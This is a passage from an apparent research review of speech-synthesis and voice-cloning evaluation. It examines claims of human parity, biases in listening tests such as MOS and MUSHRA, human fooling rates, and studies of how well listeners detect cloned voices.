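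ElevenLabs, a synthetic speech company, released Eleven v4 five days later. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, say that it supports more than 90 languages and can make a cloned voice speak another language with a native accent. They mention a new architecture and a new method for capturing a speaker's identity but do not explain either. A faster version, v4 Turbo, typically starts producing speech after about 150 milliseconds.

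Eleven v4 needs a 10-second recording, according to Webrazzi's Turkish news report on the launch, *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026). On its help page for instant cloning, ElevenLabs sets a minimum of 10 seconds but recommends one to two minutes of clean speech. Speechify, a competitor, asks for 10 to 30 seconds and a record of the speaker's consent.

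ElevenLabs' most recent round of announcements, which Murphy (2026), in *Building the interaction layer for AI*, describes, came on November 11 and included fine-tuning.

Consent checks apply only to customers of these services. Anyone can download Qwen3-TTS or Confucius4-TTS and run it on their own computer without having to prove that the speaker agreed.

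## Do claims of human parity hold up?

Since 2022, several teams have reported that listeners rate their synthetic speech as highly as recordings of real people. Most of these results are believable, but they show less than "human parity" suggests. In a 2025 study, researchers asked listeners whether each speaker was a person or a machine. Listeners judged the best open models, which anyone can download, to be human about half the time, compared with 71% to 78% of the time for real people. Two commercial services did as well as the people, though the test covered only two actors' voices.

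### What the claims say

Papers define parity in different ways. *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a Microsoft system of the same name, counts a system as human-level on a test set if its scores show no statistically significant difference from those of the matching recordings. Chen, Liu and colleagues claimed parity for VALL-E 2 because it scored above the recordings on word accuracy, naturalness and similarity. Minixhofer and colleagues ran a listening test of 20 systems and also reviewed the scores that developers had reported for them. They defined parity as a reported MOS or CMOS within 0.05 of the recordings. Three systems met that standard, and four had scored higher than the recordings.

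The table below compares five results, including those from *NaturalSpeech 3* (2024), which extended the first system's claim from one speaker to many, and from a newer model described in *SemaVoice* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). LJSpeech contains about 24 hours of one person reading aloud in English.

| System | Test material | Naturalness against recordings | Similarity to the reference clip |
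|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalSpeech (2022) | LJSpeech | CMOS −0.01 | – |
| StyleTTS 2 (2023) | LJSpeech | CMOS +0.28 | – |
| NaturalSpeech 3 (2024) | LibriSpeech | CMOS −0.08 | 0.16 above recordings |
| VALL-E 2 (2024) | LibriSpeech, 40 speakers | CMOS +0.033 | 4.61; recordings 4.13 |
| SemaVoice (2026) | Seed-TTS, English | MOS 3.98 ± 0.12; recordings 4.02 ± 0.09 | 3.89 ± 0.14; recordings 4.53 ± 0.12 |

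A positive CMOS means that listeners preferred the synthetic speech. Listeners rated StyleTTS 2 on a scale from −6 to +6, twice as wide as usual, so its score of +0.28 is roughly +0.14 on the usual scale. Tacotron 2 scored −0.27 in 2017.

Chen, Liu and colleagues do not give a margin of error for VALL-E 2's score of +0.033. The score comes from 20 raters and 40 sentences, or about 800 ratings. Tacotron 2's side-by-side test also had 800 ratings, and its margin was ±0.155. With a similar margin, VALL-E 2's true score could be between about −0.12 and +0.19. The faster version of VALL-E 2, which predicts two columns of tokens at a time, scored −0.167.

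SemaVoice's test was smaller still, with 12 raters and 20 sentences. The recordings scored 0.04 ± 0.15 higher for naturalness, which is consistent with either a tie or a modest human lead. CosyVoice 2, a 2024 system, scored 3.96, also within the margin of error. In Chinese, SemaVoice scored 4.07 and the recordings 3.94, again within the margin. Wang, Lu and colleagues call their English result "close to ground-truth quality" and do not claim parity. In both languages, their listeners found the clones clearly less like the target speaker than the speaker's own recordings were.

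### When no difference counts as success

Defining parity as "no statistically significant difference" makes it easier to claim after a small or careless test. Tan and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for at least 50 sentences, with more than 20 native speakers comparing the synthetic and human versions of each sentence side by side.

Results for VITS, an open system from 2021, show why claims of human parity need direct comparison. When judges heard clips separately, they scored VITS 4.49 for naturalness and the human recordings 4.52. The p-value was 0.24, meaning that if the two were equally natural, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about a quarter of such tests. If human-level quality only requires that the scores not differ significantly, VITS had reached it. But in the side-by-side test VITS scored −0.19, with a p-value of 0.0003, so the judges preferred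 the recordings.

NaturalSpeech scored −0.01 in a side-by-side comparison with human recordings, with a p-value of 0.69. Tan and colleagues do not report a margin of error, but a gap and its p-value give a rough estimate of one. Their five side-by-side results imply margins between about 0.05 and 0.1, so the test would probably have detected a human lead much larger than 0.1. This is good evidence of a near-tie on LJSpeech, although repeated tests at Google have shown that the usual formulas make such margins too narrow.

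The choice of human recordings also affected the result. Some LJSpeech clips have an odd rhythm, and Tan and colleagues let the judges exclude them, which made the test harder for NaturalSpeech. Without the exclusions, NaturalSpeech scored +0.09, ahead of the human reader. That is 0.10 higher than its score with the exclusions, a difference half the size of the gap between VITS and the recordings.

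Scores from different teams are also inconsistent. In the StyleTTS 2 paper's direct comparison, listeners preferred the system to samples of NaturalSpeech by 1.07 points. Its lead over the human reader was only 0.28. If NaturalSpeech matched the reader, the two leads should have been about equal. The panels and clips differed, so at least one of the results must depend on the details of its test.

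### How a clone can beat the speaker on similarity

VALL-E 2's clones scored 4.61 ± 0.19 for similarity to the original speakers, while the speakers' own recordings scored 4.13 ± 0.32. This seems impossible at first, because nobody can sound more like a person than that person does. If the two sets of ratings are independent, the difference is 0.48 ± 0.37, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

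Chen, Liu and colleagues do not explain the result, but the likely reason is the same as in automatic similarity tests. Listeners compared each sample with the reference clip. The human sample was a separate recording, while VALL-E 2 continued the clip, copying its mood and acoustics as well as the voice. Listeners could easily have rated it as more similar for that reason.

Two other results support this explanation. The original VALL-E, which Chen, Liu and colleagues retrained for comparison, also outscored the real recordings, with 4.45, even though listeners found its speech less natural. Speaker-recognition software scored the real recordings higher than VALL-E 2's clones.

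The advantage also disappeared on VCTK, where Chen, Liu and colleagues tested 60 speakers with reference clips of different lengths:

| Length of reference clip | Similarity of recordings | Similarity of VALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.47 | 4.42 |
| 5 seconds | 4.53 | 4.28 |
| 10 seconds | 4.74 | 3.95 |

A longer clip should help the system by giving it more of the speaker's voice, but it also gives listeners more to compare, and they seem to have used it to recognise the real speaker and reject the clone. The faster version did better with ten-second clips, scoring 4.26, but its margin was ±0.42. VALL-E 2 therefore matched the real speakers' similarity scores on VCTK only when listeners had about three seconds of speech to judge from.

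### Asking whether the speaker is human

All these tests ask how good a clip is, or which of two clips is better. Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *The State Of TTS*, instead played single clips and asked whether a person or a machine was speaking. Listeners had to choose one or the other. The human fooling rate (HFR) is the percentage of judgements in which they chose "human". If N listeners each judge T clips from a system, then

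HFR = 100 × (number of "human" answers) / (N × T)

If 30 listeners judge 30 clips each and answer "human" 450 times, the rate is 450 out of 900, or 50%.

The team recruited 135 native speakers of American English through Prolific and collected more than 30,300 ratings, including some for a MUSHRA test. At least 30 people rated each system on 30 sentences. Raters wore headphones and had to finish each clip before answering. The instructions told them what to listen for, including robotic sound, flat delivery, odd pauses, inappropriate emotion and mispronunciations.

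Listeners sometimes mistake real people for machines. On LJSpeech, they called the human reader human only 78% of the time. Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues attribute such mistakes to flaws in the recordings and unusual speaking styles. If listeners couldn't tell a system's clips from the reader's, they would also call the system human about 78% of the time, so that is the target. A system that scored 100% would be more convincing than a real person.

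The gap between the two rates also gives a rough idea of how often a listener would be right. If half the clips were human and half synthetic, and people answered as they did in this study, then

accuracy = 50% + (human rate − system's rate) / 2

StyleTTS 2 scored 61% on LJSpeech, 17 points below the human recordings, although its developers had reported that listeners preferred it to the human reader. Listeners could tell the two apart, but the gap corresponds to an accuracy of only 58.5% on a single clip, where guessing would give 50%.

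The study used three sets of recordings of people reading aloud and a fourth, Expresso, in which professional voice actors speak expressively, as if in conversation. The systems cloned the voices of two Expresso actors from reference clips. LibriTTS is a version of LibriSpeech prepared for speech synthesis.

| Speaker | LJSpeech | LibriTTS | LibriSpeech | Expresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 78.3% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
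| PlayHT (commercial) | – | – | – | 71.5% |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | – | – | – | 69.9% |
| F5-TTS | 49.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-SoVITS | 41.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% | 44.6% |
| XTTS | 59.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| StyleTTS 2 | 61.3% | 45.7% | 45.7% | 38.6% |
| VoiceCraft | 37.3% | 28.3% | 31.0% | 30.5% |

The margins of error are about 3 points for the first three collections and 4 for Expresso. Every open model fell well short of real people on every collection. The best open result was StyleTTS 2's 61% on LJSpeech, where it had an advantage because it had trained on that collection.

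PlayHT and ElevenLabs each scored within a point of the actors. The margin of error for such a difference is about 6 points, so the result is consistent with parity but also with a gap of several points in either direction. It is still much stronger evidence of parity than a tie in MOS, because the same test easily separated the actors from the open models. The next-best system, F5-TTS, was 20 points behind.

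### Fine-tuning and giveaways

Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues then fine-tuned F5-TTS and VoiceCraft, the best and worst open models in the Expresso test, on 40 hours of the actors' Expresso recordings. VoiceCraft rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, while F5-TTS rose from 50.3% to 52.2%, which is within the margin of error. Both remained far behind the actors. Lack of exposure to expressive speech was therefore a large part of VoiceCraft's problem but not of F5-TTS's, at least with this amount of data.

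In a further test, 15 listeners heard one of the actors' voices and had to say which flaws made a clip sound synthetic. They could choose several from a list of nine:

| Flaw | Open models | Commercial systems | Real actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice sounds digital | 36.1% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Odd pauses | 22.8% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Flat delivery | 20.6% | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| Odd pitch | 17.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
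| Emotion that doesn't fit | 11.4% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Lack of human quirks | 11.4% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Mispronounced words | 9.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Skipped or repeated words | 7.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Digital artefacts | 5.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The open models' most common giveaway was the sound of the voice itself. Pauses and flat delivery came next. Both are problems of prosody, which was already the most common problem in Tacotron 2's harder test. Wrong words were a much less common giveaway, so a low word error rate, which developers often report, rules out only some of the less common giveaways.

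The commercial systems' profile was close to the real actor's. Listeners complained that the systems' delivery was flat about twice as often as they did for the actor, but with 15 listeners and such low percentages, the difference may be due to chance.

### Limits of the fooling test

The finding that commercial systems match human speakers is based on two professional actors, whose clean recordings suit cloning. *The State Of TTS* mentions ten systems in its introduction, five of them commercial, but reports results for only seven, two of them commercial.

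The fooling rate also depends on how suspicious listeners are. Everyone in this study knew that some clips were synthetic and had a list of flaws in mind, which probably lowered the scores for both human and synthetic clips. A different mix of clips or different instructions could change both scores. A system's rate therefore means little without the rate for human recordings from the same test.

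The same average can result from very different kinds of failure. F5-TTS's rate would be about 50% if 71% of its clips were as convincing as the actors and the rest fooled nobody, or if every clip had the same slight flaw. The first system would suit a studio that can throw out bad takes, but the second might not.

The test also ignores likeness, so a convincing voice would get full marks even if it belonged to the wrong person.

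Finally, the team tested the models before Qwen3-TTS, Eleven v4 and Google's current cloning models came out. F5-TTS, the best open model on Expresso, now trails newer open systems in speaker similarity on the Seed-TTS test. So the 50% rate is more likely to understate than overstate what open models can do in late 2026.

### Speech that people like but don't believe

Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues also ran a MUSHRA test on the Expresso speech. XTTS scored 76.6 out of 100, at least level with the real actors, who scored 74.8. But listeners judged XTTS to be human only 41.8% of the time. PlayHT and ElevenLabs scored 85.4 and 80.4, well above the actors, but were judged human about as often as the actors were.

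StyleTTS 2 had similar results on LJSpeech. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2025), by a partly overlapping team, repeated the comparison with the human reader and found a CMOS of +0.21 ± 0.12 on the usual seven-point scale. Listeners do seem to prefer StyleTTS 2's version of these sentences, as its developers reported. But in the fooling test, listeners called StyleTTS 2 human 17 percentage points less often than the reader.

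These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. A listener may like a smooth, even reading and still notice that it sounds slightly digital. A positive CMOS shows that people like the synthetic speech at least as much as the recording, but not that they would mistake it for a recording.

### Easy references

A comparison with human speech is less demanding when the human recording is weak. *Controllable Speaking Styles Using a Large Language Model* (2023) describes LJSpeech as "relatively inexpressive" and warns that listeners may favour any added variation when the text calls for an expressive reading. A system could therefore be rated above a flat human recording because it sounds livelier.

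LJSpeech clips also come from longer passages of continuous reading, so a sentence that sounded right in the middle of a chapter can sound odd alone. The StyleTTS 2 paper suggests that this is why listeners preferred its system to the human recordings. On VCTK, whose sentences do not belong to a story, the preference disappeared and the CMOS was −0.02.

Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues argue that flat reference recordings make progress look faster than it is. Their figures support this only in part. StyleTTS 2 fell from 61% with LJSpeech to 39% with the expressive actors, and XTTS fell from 59% to 42%, but F5-TTS stayed at 50% and GPT-SoVITS rose slightly. StyleTTS 2 may also have fallen partly because it had trained on the LJSpeech voice and lost that advantage with the actors.

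The team recommends using collections on which human speech itself has a high fooling rate. By that rule, LJSpeech would be the best of the four, since its reader scored 78% and the actors 71%. The human rate evidently does not measure expressiveness, so a researcher who wants a demanding reference has to choose expressive speech deliberately.

### Marks for matching the recording

Another problem with MUSHRA is that listeners hear a labelled human recording and may score the other clips by how closely they match it. Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues call this reference-matching bias. They studied it with 492 native speakers of Hindi and Tamil, who gave 246,000 ratings to human recordings, degraded clips and three systems trained on those languages.

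In a Tamil MUSHRA test, StyleTTS 2 scored 71.4 and the human recordings 85.2. But when 15 listeners compared the two side by side in a blind test, they preferred StyleTTS 2, with a CMOS of +0.24 ± 0.09. The researchers then repeated the MUSHRA test without the labelled recording, leaving only the hidden copy. StyleTTS 2's score rose to 76.6 and the recordings' score fell to 78.7. The gap shrank from 14 points to 2, so most of it seems to have come from including the labelled recording.

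In the Hindi test, the anchor, a degraded clip that should score low, got 70.8, higher than all three synthetic voices. The researchers made it in a standard way, by removing the high frequencies from the human recording, which makes it sound muffled. The clip kept the exact timing and intonation of the labelled recording, and listeners apparently gave it a higher score for that.

The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of this bias. *Rethinking MUSHRA* finds that it lowers the scores of synthetic speech, while *The State Of TTS* attributes inflated scores to it. Both can be right, because listeners who reward closeness to a recording may overrate a system that copies its delivery, even if the voice sounds slightly digital, and underrate one that reads the sentence well but differently. The score then depends on how closely the system's delivery happens to match the recording, which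 has little to do with whether it sounds human.

### Scores that depend on the other clips

People also tend to use the whole rating scale whatever they hear, which is called range-equalising bias. For the Tamil test, the researchers built a deliberately bad anchor by flattening the pitch of synthetic speech, slowing it down and adding mispronunciations. It scored 20 out of 100 in the ordinary test but 45 when listeners had to follow detailed guidelines and count specific faults, so the first score partly reflected its position as the worst clip on the page.

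Good synthetic speech also gets higher marks among poor systems than among excellent ones, which is one reason older systems' scores fall when researchers retest them beside newer ones. Rankings are more stable. When Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues added a stronger system to the Hindi test and entered VITS twice, the original systems stayed in the same order, and the two copies of VITS scored 69.0 and 68.5.

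The usual check on careless listeners also affects the result. The MUSHRA standard excludes anyone who scores the hidden human recording below 90 out of 100 in more than 15% of cases, which assumes that the human recording is always the best clip. As the researchers raised the threshold, the human score rose and the systems' scores fell, because the rule removed listeners who had found fault with the recordings. A team can therefore widen or narrow the measured gap between synthetic and human speech by choosing which listeners to keep.

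The detailed guidelines made ratings more consistent. In Tamil, they cut the spread of scores by 53%, although the test took nearly twice as long. In an English test that used the guidelines and removed the label, StyleTTS 2 scored 78.5 and the LJSpeech reader 79.6, compared with 73.3 and 82.6 in the ordinary test. The revised test agrees better with the side-by-side results, but it still measures quality rather than whether a listener would believe the voice is human.

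### Twenty systems on the same test

Many of these difficulties come from comparing results across papers, which Minixhofer and colleagues avoided by giving all 20 of their systems the same speakers and sentences. They used speech from clean audiobooks, noisy audiobooks, YouTube videos and children talking to a virtual tutor.

The developers' claims of parity held up poorly, as both systems scored below the human recordings. StyleTTS 2 scored −0.66 ± 0.23 and F5-TTS scored −0.34 ± 0.18, although F5-TTS's developers had reported +0.31 on the Seed-TTS sentences. These results show that parity on one collection does not always carry over to others. They do not show that the original results were wrong, because the material was harder than in the developers' tests and StyleTTS 2 had to clone unfamiliar voices instead of using one it had trained on.

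Only one system, Vevo, tied with human recordings in the side-by-side test, at +0.08 ± 0.18. But when listeners rated clips separately, it scored 3.36, clearly below the 3.70 for recordings. Tacotron 2 had the opposite result, as separate ratings had suggested a tie but the direct comparison found a difference. A tie in either kind of test therefore needs support from the other.

Two systems matched the real speakers on similarity. MaskGCT scored 4.39 and E2-TTS scored 4.37, the same as a second recording of the real person. E2-TTS also had the highest naturalness score of the 20 systems, at 3.41, but the real recordings scored about 0.3 points higher.

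### Can software settle the question?

The same ratings let Minixhofer and colleagues check how well automatic measures agree with people. They compared TTSDS2 with 16 other measures, using the Spearman correlation, which shows how similarly two methods rank the systems. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The table gives the correlation with listeners' naturalness ratings for four of the measures:

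| Measure | Clean audiobooks | Noisy audiobooks | YouTube | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSDS2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Speaker similarity (RawNet3) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| UTMOS | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Word error rate | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.28 | −0.45 |

Lower word error rates are better, so perfect agreement in the last row would be a correlation of −1. The actual correlations are weak, so a system's accuracy rank is a poor predictor of how natural people find it.

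UTMOS, a neural network that predicts MOS, was moderately useful for audiobooks but useless for YouTube videos and children's speech. *NaturalSpeech 3* cites a UTMOS score 0.16 above that of the human recordings as evidence of human-level quality. The score is some evidence, since that test used audiobooks, but UTMOS's ranking of 20 systems only moderately matched listeners' rankings, so it can't establish that a system matches human speech.

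TTSDS2 was the only measure whose correlation with listeners' ratings was at least 0.50 for every kind of speech and every type of rating, with an average of 0.67. Its developers, Minixhofer and colleagues, chose its features before comparing it with the ratings, so they are less likely to have fitted it to them. But its correlation never exceeded 0.8, it can miss cases where a system speaks the wrong words, and it does not cover long passages. Its developers say that it can't replace listeners.

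### What preference leaderboards can show

Public leaderboards collect votes from people who hear two systems and choose the one they prefer. They can compare dozens of models, including commercial ones whose developers publish few details, and add new models as soon as they appear. With enough votes, they can also reveal small differences that a panel of 12 or 20 people would miss.

Elo predicts votes only from the differences between systems' ratings, so adding 500 points to every system would not change any prediction. If all the voices are synthetic, the ratings can't show whether the leader is indistinguishable from a person or just the best of a poor group.

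Human recordings would give the ratings a reference point. A system that won 60% of its votes against them would rate about 70 points higher (400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4)). The recordings would need to match the systems' voices and texts, because otherwise the votes would also reflect which voice or script people liked.

Even then, the ratings would measure preference. StyleTTS 2 would probably rank above the human reader on LJSpeech because listeners like it better, even though they more often recognise it as a machine. Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues tested whether models could fool listeners, choosing the models partly because they did well on leaderboards. No open model came closer than 17 points to real people.

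## Can listeners tell a cloned voice from the person?

Listeners who don't know the speaker often can't tell a good clone from a human recording. In one 2025 study they did hardly better than guessing. They are a little better at noticing that a clone and a real recording don't sound like the same person, but they often also think two real recordings of one person are of different people.

Judging whether speech is human and judging whether a voice belongs to a particular person are separate abilities. The human fooling rate measures only whether a clip passes as human speech. Someone who gets a call in a relative's cloned voice also has to judge whether it is really the relative speaking, usually without knowing that the voice might be fake.

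### Forty people and their clones

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether synthetic voices can seem more human than real ones. Other psychologists had found that people label some AI-generated portraits as human more often than they do photographs of real people.

The team took 40 speakers from VCTK, nearly all British or American, and cloned each one with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service from about four minutes of recorded sentences. They used one sentence per voice from a standard reading passage, with a different sentence for each clone than for its original. The team also made 40 generic voices with an ElevenLabs tool that generates a voice for a chosen gender, age and accent.

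Three groups of 50 native English speakers living in the UK each took part in a separate experiment. They rated how real each voice sounded from 0 to 100, then heard the clips again and labelled each one "human" or "AI-generated".

| Experiment | Voices | Labelled human | Realness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | People | 81% | 64.0 |
| 1a | Generic voices | 41% | 44.7 |
| 1b | People | 62% | 57.6 |
| 1b | Clones | 58% | 56.6 |
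| 2 | People | 72% | 63.8 |
| 2 | Clones | 70% | 63.0 |
| 2 | Generic voices | 39% | 47.4 |

Listeners easily distinguished the generic voices from the people, but not the clones from the people. None of the differences between clones and people in the table is statistically significant. In experiment 1b, the people scored 1.05 ± 3.6 points higher than the clones for realness, so the true gap could be anywhere from nearly 5 points in the people's favour to about 2.5 in the clones' favour.

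Lavan and colleagues found that cloned voices did not, on average, sound more real than the people's own voices, unlike generated faces, which can look more real than real ones. Some clones scored higher than their originals, but each comparison used one short clip of the clone and one of the person.

Listeners in all three experiments heard the same 40 human recordings, but they labelled them human 81%, 62% or 72% of the time, depending on the experiment. The people sounded obviously real alongside the weaker generic voices, but listeners began to doubt them when the other voices were convincing clones.

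Listeners also rated the clones as slightly more dominant than the people, 49.4 against 44.0 out of 100, before being told that some voices were synthetic. The clones therefore differed in some way that affected listeners' ratings, but listeners could not use the difference to pick them out.

### What the clean-up removed

Lavan and colleagues chose human recordings without reading mistakes and regenerated any synthetic clips that had audible faults. They then removed background noise, breaths and long silences from every clip, and matched the volume.

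Because faulty clips were regenerated, the study measured selected output rather than the service's first attempts. This is a fair test of a prepared fake, such as a voicemail or a video soundtrack, because a forger can also discard bad takes. It is a less fair test of a live call, where the system has to get each sentence right the first time.

Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and noise from the human recordings, which probably made them less convincing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, report that every listener in one test correctly classified six of the recordings. All six were of real people and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um", the kinds of detail that Lavan and colleagues removed or avoided.

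However, the clean-up may have hindered listeners less than this suggests. Barrington and colleagues' listeners often said they relied on breathing and background noise, but the average level of background noise had no significant effect on their performance. The weakest fifth of listeners mentioned breathing as often as inflection, while the best fifth mentioned inflection most.

### Rougher recordings of 220 people

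Barrington and colleagues used the same kind of ElevenLabs service with less preparation. They used recordings that 220 Americans had made of themselves online, some reading aloud and some answering questions in their own words. They cloned each voice from only the speaker's first two recordings, then had the clone repeat what the speaker had said in the others. They trimmed the silence at each end and adjusted the volume, but do not mention removing breaths or faulty output.

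In one of two tests, 300 people heard single clips, half of them synthetic, and labelled each as real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. On average, they did clearly better than chance, but 21% of them did no better than chance on the clones.

Listeners took 39% of the clones for real people, well below the 58% and 70% in Lavan and colleagues' experiments. The difference in preparation is one likely reason. Lavan and colleagues also gave the cloning service more speech from each person and used only read sentences.

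In an older study, *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people listened to English or Mandarin speech. Those who heard one clip at a time correctly identified 73.0% of the synthetic clips and 67.8% of the real ones. Those who heard a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence picked out the synthetic one 85.6% of the time. But the synthetic speech came from VITS, the 2021 system that listeners had also rated below human recordings in side-by-side tests, and each model had been trained at length on a single speaker. The 73% and the later 61% therefore come from different tasks as well as different generations of technology.

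### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The percentage of fakes that listeners catch depends partly on how suspicious they are. Someone who labels everything "fake" catches all of them. Psychologists separate this response bias from the ability to hear a difference with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). If h is the share of real clips that listeners call human, and f is the share of synthetic clips that they call human, then

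d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. A d′ of zero means that listeners can't distinguish the two kinds of clip at all. In Lavan and colleagues' experiment 1b, h was 62% and f was 58%, which gives 0.305 − 0.202, or about 0.1.

| Test | Real clips called human | Synthetic clips called human | Accuracy with equal numbers of each | d′ |
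|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | 68% | 27% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 39% | 64% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, experiment 1b | 62% | 58% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, experiment 2, clones | 72% | 70% | 51% | 0.1 |

These d′ values come from the overall percentages, so they can differ a little from an average over individual listeners.

If Barrington and colleagues' listeners had been more suspicious and had called only 50% of the real clips human, then with the same d′ they would have called about 23% of the clones human, catching 77% of them instead of 61%. They would have been no better at telling clones from real voices, even though the higher catch rate could be reported as a large improvement. Overall accuracy would have stayed at about 63% or 64%.

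The share of fakes in the test matters as well. Take 1,000 clips and the rates from Barrington and colleagues:

| | 500 fakes | 10 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 304 | 6 |
| Real clips wrongly called fake | 163 | 323 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Accuracy of someone who always answers "human" | 50% | 99% |

With only 10 fakes, accuracy rises slightly, but 323 of the 329 clips that the listener calls fake are real. A listener who called every clip real would be 99% accurate but would miss all 10 fakes.

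This calculation assumes that listeners behave the same way however rare the fakes are. In some support of this, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) found in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* that the share of fakes had no significant effect on how well people told real political speeches from fabricated ones. But listeners' behaviour changed with the quality of the fakes in Lavan and colleagues' experiments, so the assumption may not hold everywhere.

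Published figures for how accurately listeners detect voice deepfakes vary widely. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* and found that many reported accuracy between 60% and 80%. One reported 42%, and another reported only 16% for clips that mixed real and synthetic speech, in a test that offered three answers instead of two. Five of the studies used clips from collections made for detection contests between 2017 and 2021, so the usual 60% to 80% probably overstates how well listeners detect current clones.

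### Is it the same person?

In their other test, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not tell the listeners that some voices might be synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time.

That figure needs a baseline, because people also misjudge real recordings. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, provide one on a much larger scale, with 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners. They used interviews and podcasts with 100 American public figures, and cloned the voices with Sonic 3, a commercial system from the company Cartesia. This table shows how often listeners answered "same" when they compared a real recording with each kind of second clip:

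| Second clip | Tang and Groh, average | Barrington and colleagues, median listener |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% | – |
| A different recording of the same person | 69% | 100% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% | 83% |
| A recording of someone else | 26% | 11% |
| A clone of someone else | 27% | 4% |

Tang and Groh's listeners accepted a clone as the same person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for a genuine second recording and 26% for a different person. The clone therefore scored 10 points below the real voice and closed (59 − 26) / (69 − 26), or about 77%, of the gap between a different person and the real one. The same calculation gives 81% for Barrington and colleagues' clones, although their figures are medians.

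The two baselines are far apart, probably because of how the clips were recorded. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips for the same project, likely with the same microphone in the same room. Tang and Groh's clips came from different occasions, so the speaker's mood and the sound of the room could differ between them. When Tang and Groh used two parts of a single recording, the rate rose to 91%.

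In VALL-E 2's similarity test, a clone could win by copying the mood and acoustics of the reference clip. Tang and Groh also avoided this problem, by making each clone from one recording and having listeners compare it with another recording. The real recording still beat the clone in this test.

Individual clones varied widely around these averages. For 26% of the clone pairs, most listeners said the two clips came from different people, and for another 16% the vote was tied. With only about ten votes per pair, some of these results are due to chance.

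Clones of one person also resemble each other closely. When Barrington and colleagues paired two clones of the same speaker, at least three-quarters of the listeners answered "same" every time, compared with 59% for two real recordings. In a software test, Google's 2018 clones of each speaker also formed a tight cluster beside the real speaker. Clones seem to vary less than a person's voice does from one recording to the next.

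Tang and Groh then tested whether scores from speaker-recognition networks match people's judgments. The best of the 11 models accounted for 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' answers. With every model, listeners gave fewer "same" answers to synthetic clips with high cosine similarity to the reference than would be expected for real clips with the same scores. Automatic similarity scores, which developers quote for almost every new cloning system, may therefore make clones look closer to the speaker than they sound.

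### Knowing the speaker

Most listeners in these studies were judging strangers' voices. Even when Tang and Groh used celebrities' voices, listeners failed to identify the first speaker from a list of four names in 78% of trials. Lavan and colleagues point out that people form detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool people who know the speaker well.

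There is little direct evidence on whether listeners can tell a cloned voice from the person. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (2025), researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated clones and recordings of themselves and their friends for traits such as trustworthiness and competence, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Strangers tended to rate the clones above the recordings. Friends rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower, and gave higher ratings to clones they found closer to the original. Familiar listeners evidently noticed how accurate a clone was, but the ratings don't show how often they would have identified one as a clone.

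A small Mandarin study found that knowing the speaker did not make listeners significantly more accurate at judging whether two voices matched. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, asked 17 people whether two sentences came from the same speaker, using both strangers and acquaintances. Listeners were right for 91.7% of pairs of natural speech and 85.1% of pairs that combined a natural and a synthetic clip. They answered faster and rated similarity more strictly when they knew the speaker. The test covered only four speakers, and the synthetic clips came from voice conversion, so they kept a human speaker's delivery.

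Listeners can fail to recognise a clone even when they know the speaker. One study in Gohsen and colleagues' review tested listeners on a clone of a university professor they knew, and they recognised the clone correctly only 37% of the time. They could also answer "no idea", so this result can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

Ben Gibb-Reid of the University of York and Jennifer Williams of the University of Southampton plan to have members of the public compare genuine recordings of the actor Michael Caine with a licensed ElevenLabs clone, according to the University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026). The August announcement gives the study's aims but no results. Gibb-Reid says the team will look for linguistic features that reveal whether a recording is authentic.

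### Language, length and distraction

Native speakers have an advantage in spotting synthetic speech in their own language, according to one large study that both Sun and colleagues and Gohsen and colleagues review. The language itself may matter less. Mai and colleagues recruited fluent listeners for English and Mandarin and found fakes equally hard to detect in both.

A familiar accent can also make listeners more likely to think a voice is human without helping them tell real voices from synthetic ones. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, British listeners called voices human more often when the accent was British than when it was American, and this effect did not differ consistently between real and synthetic voices.

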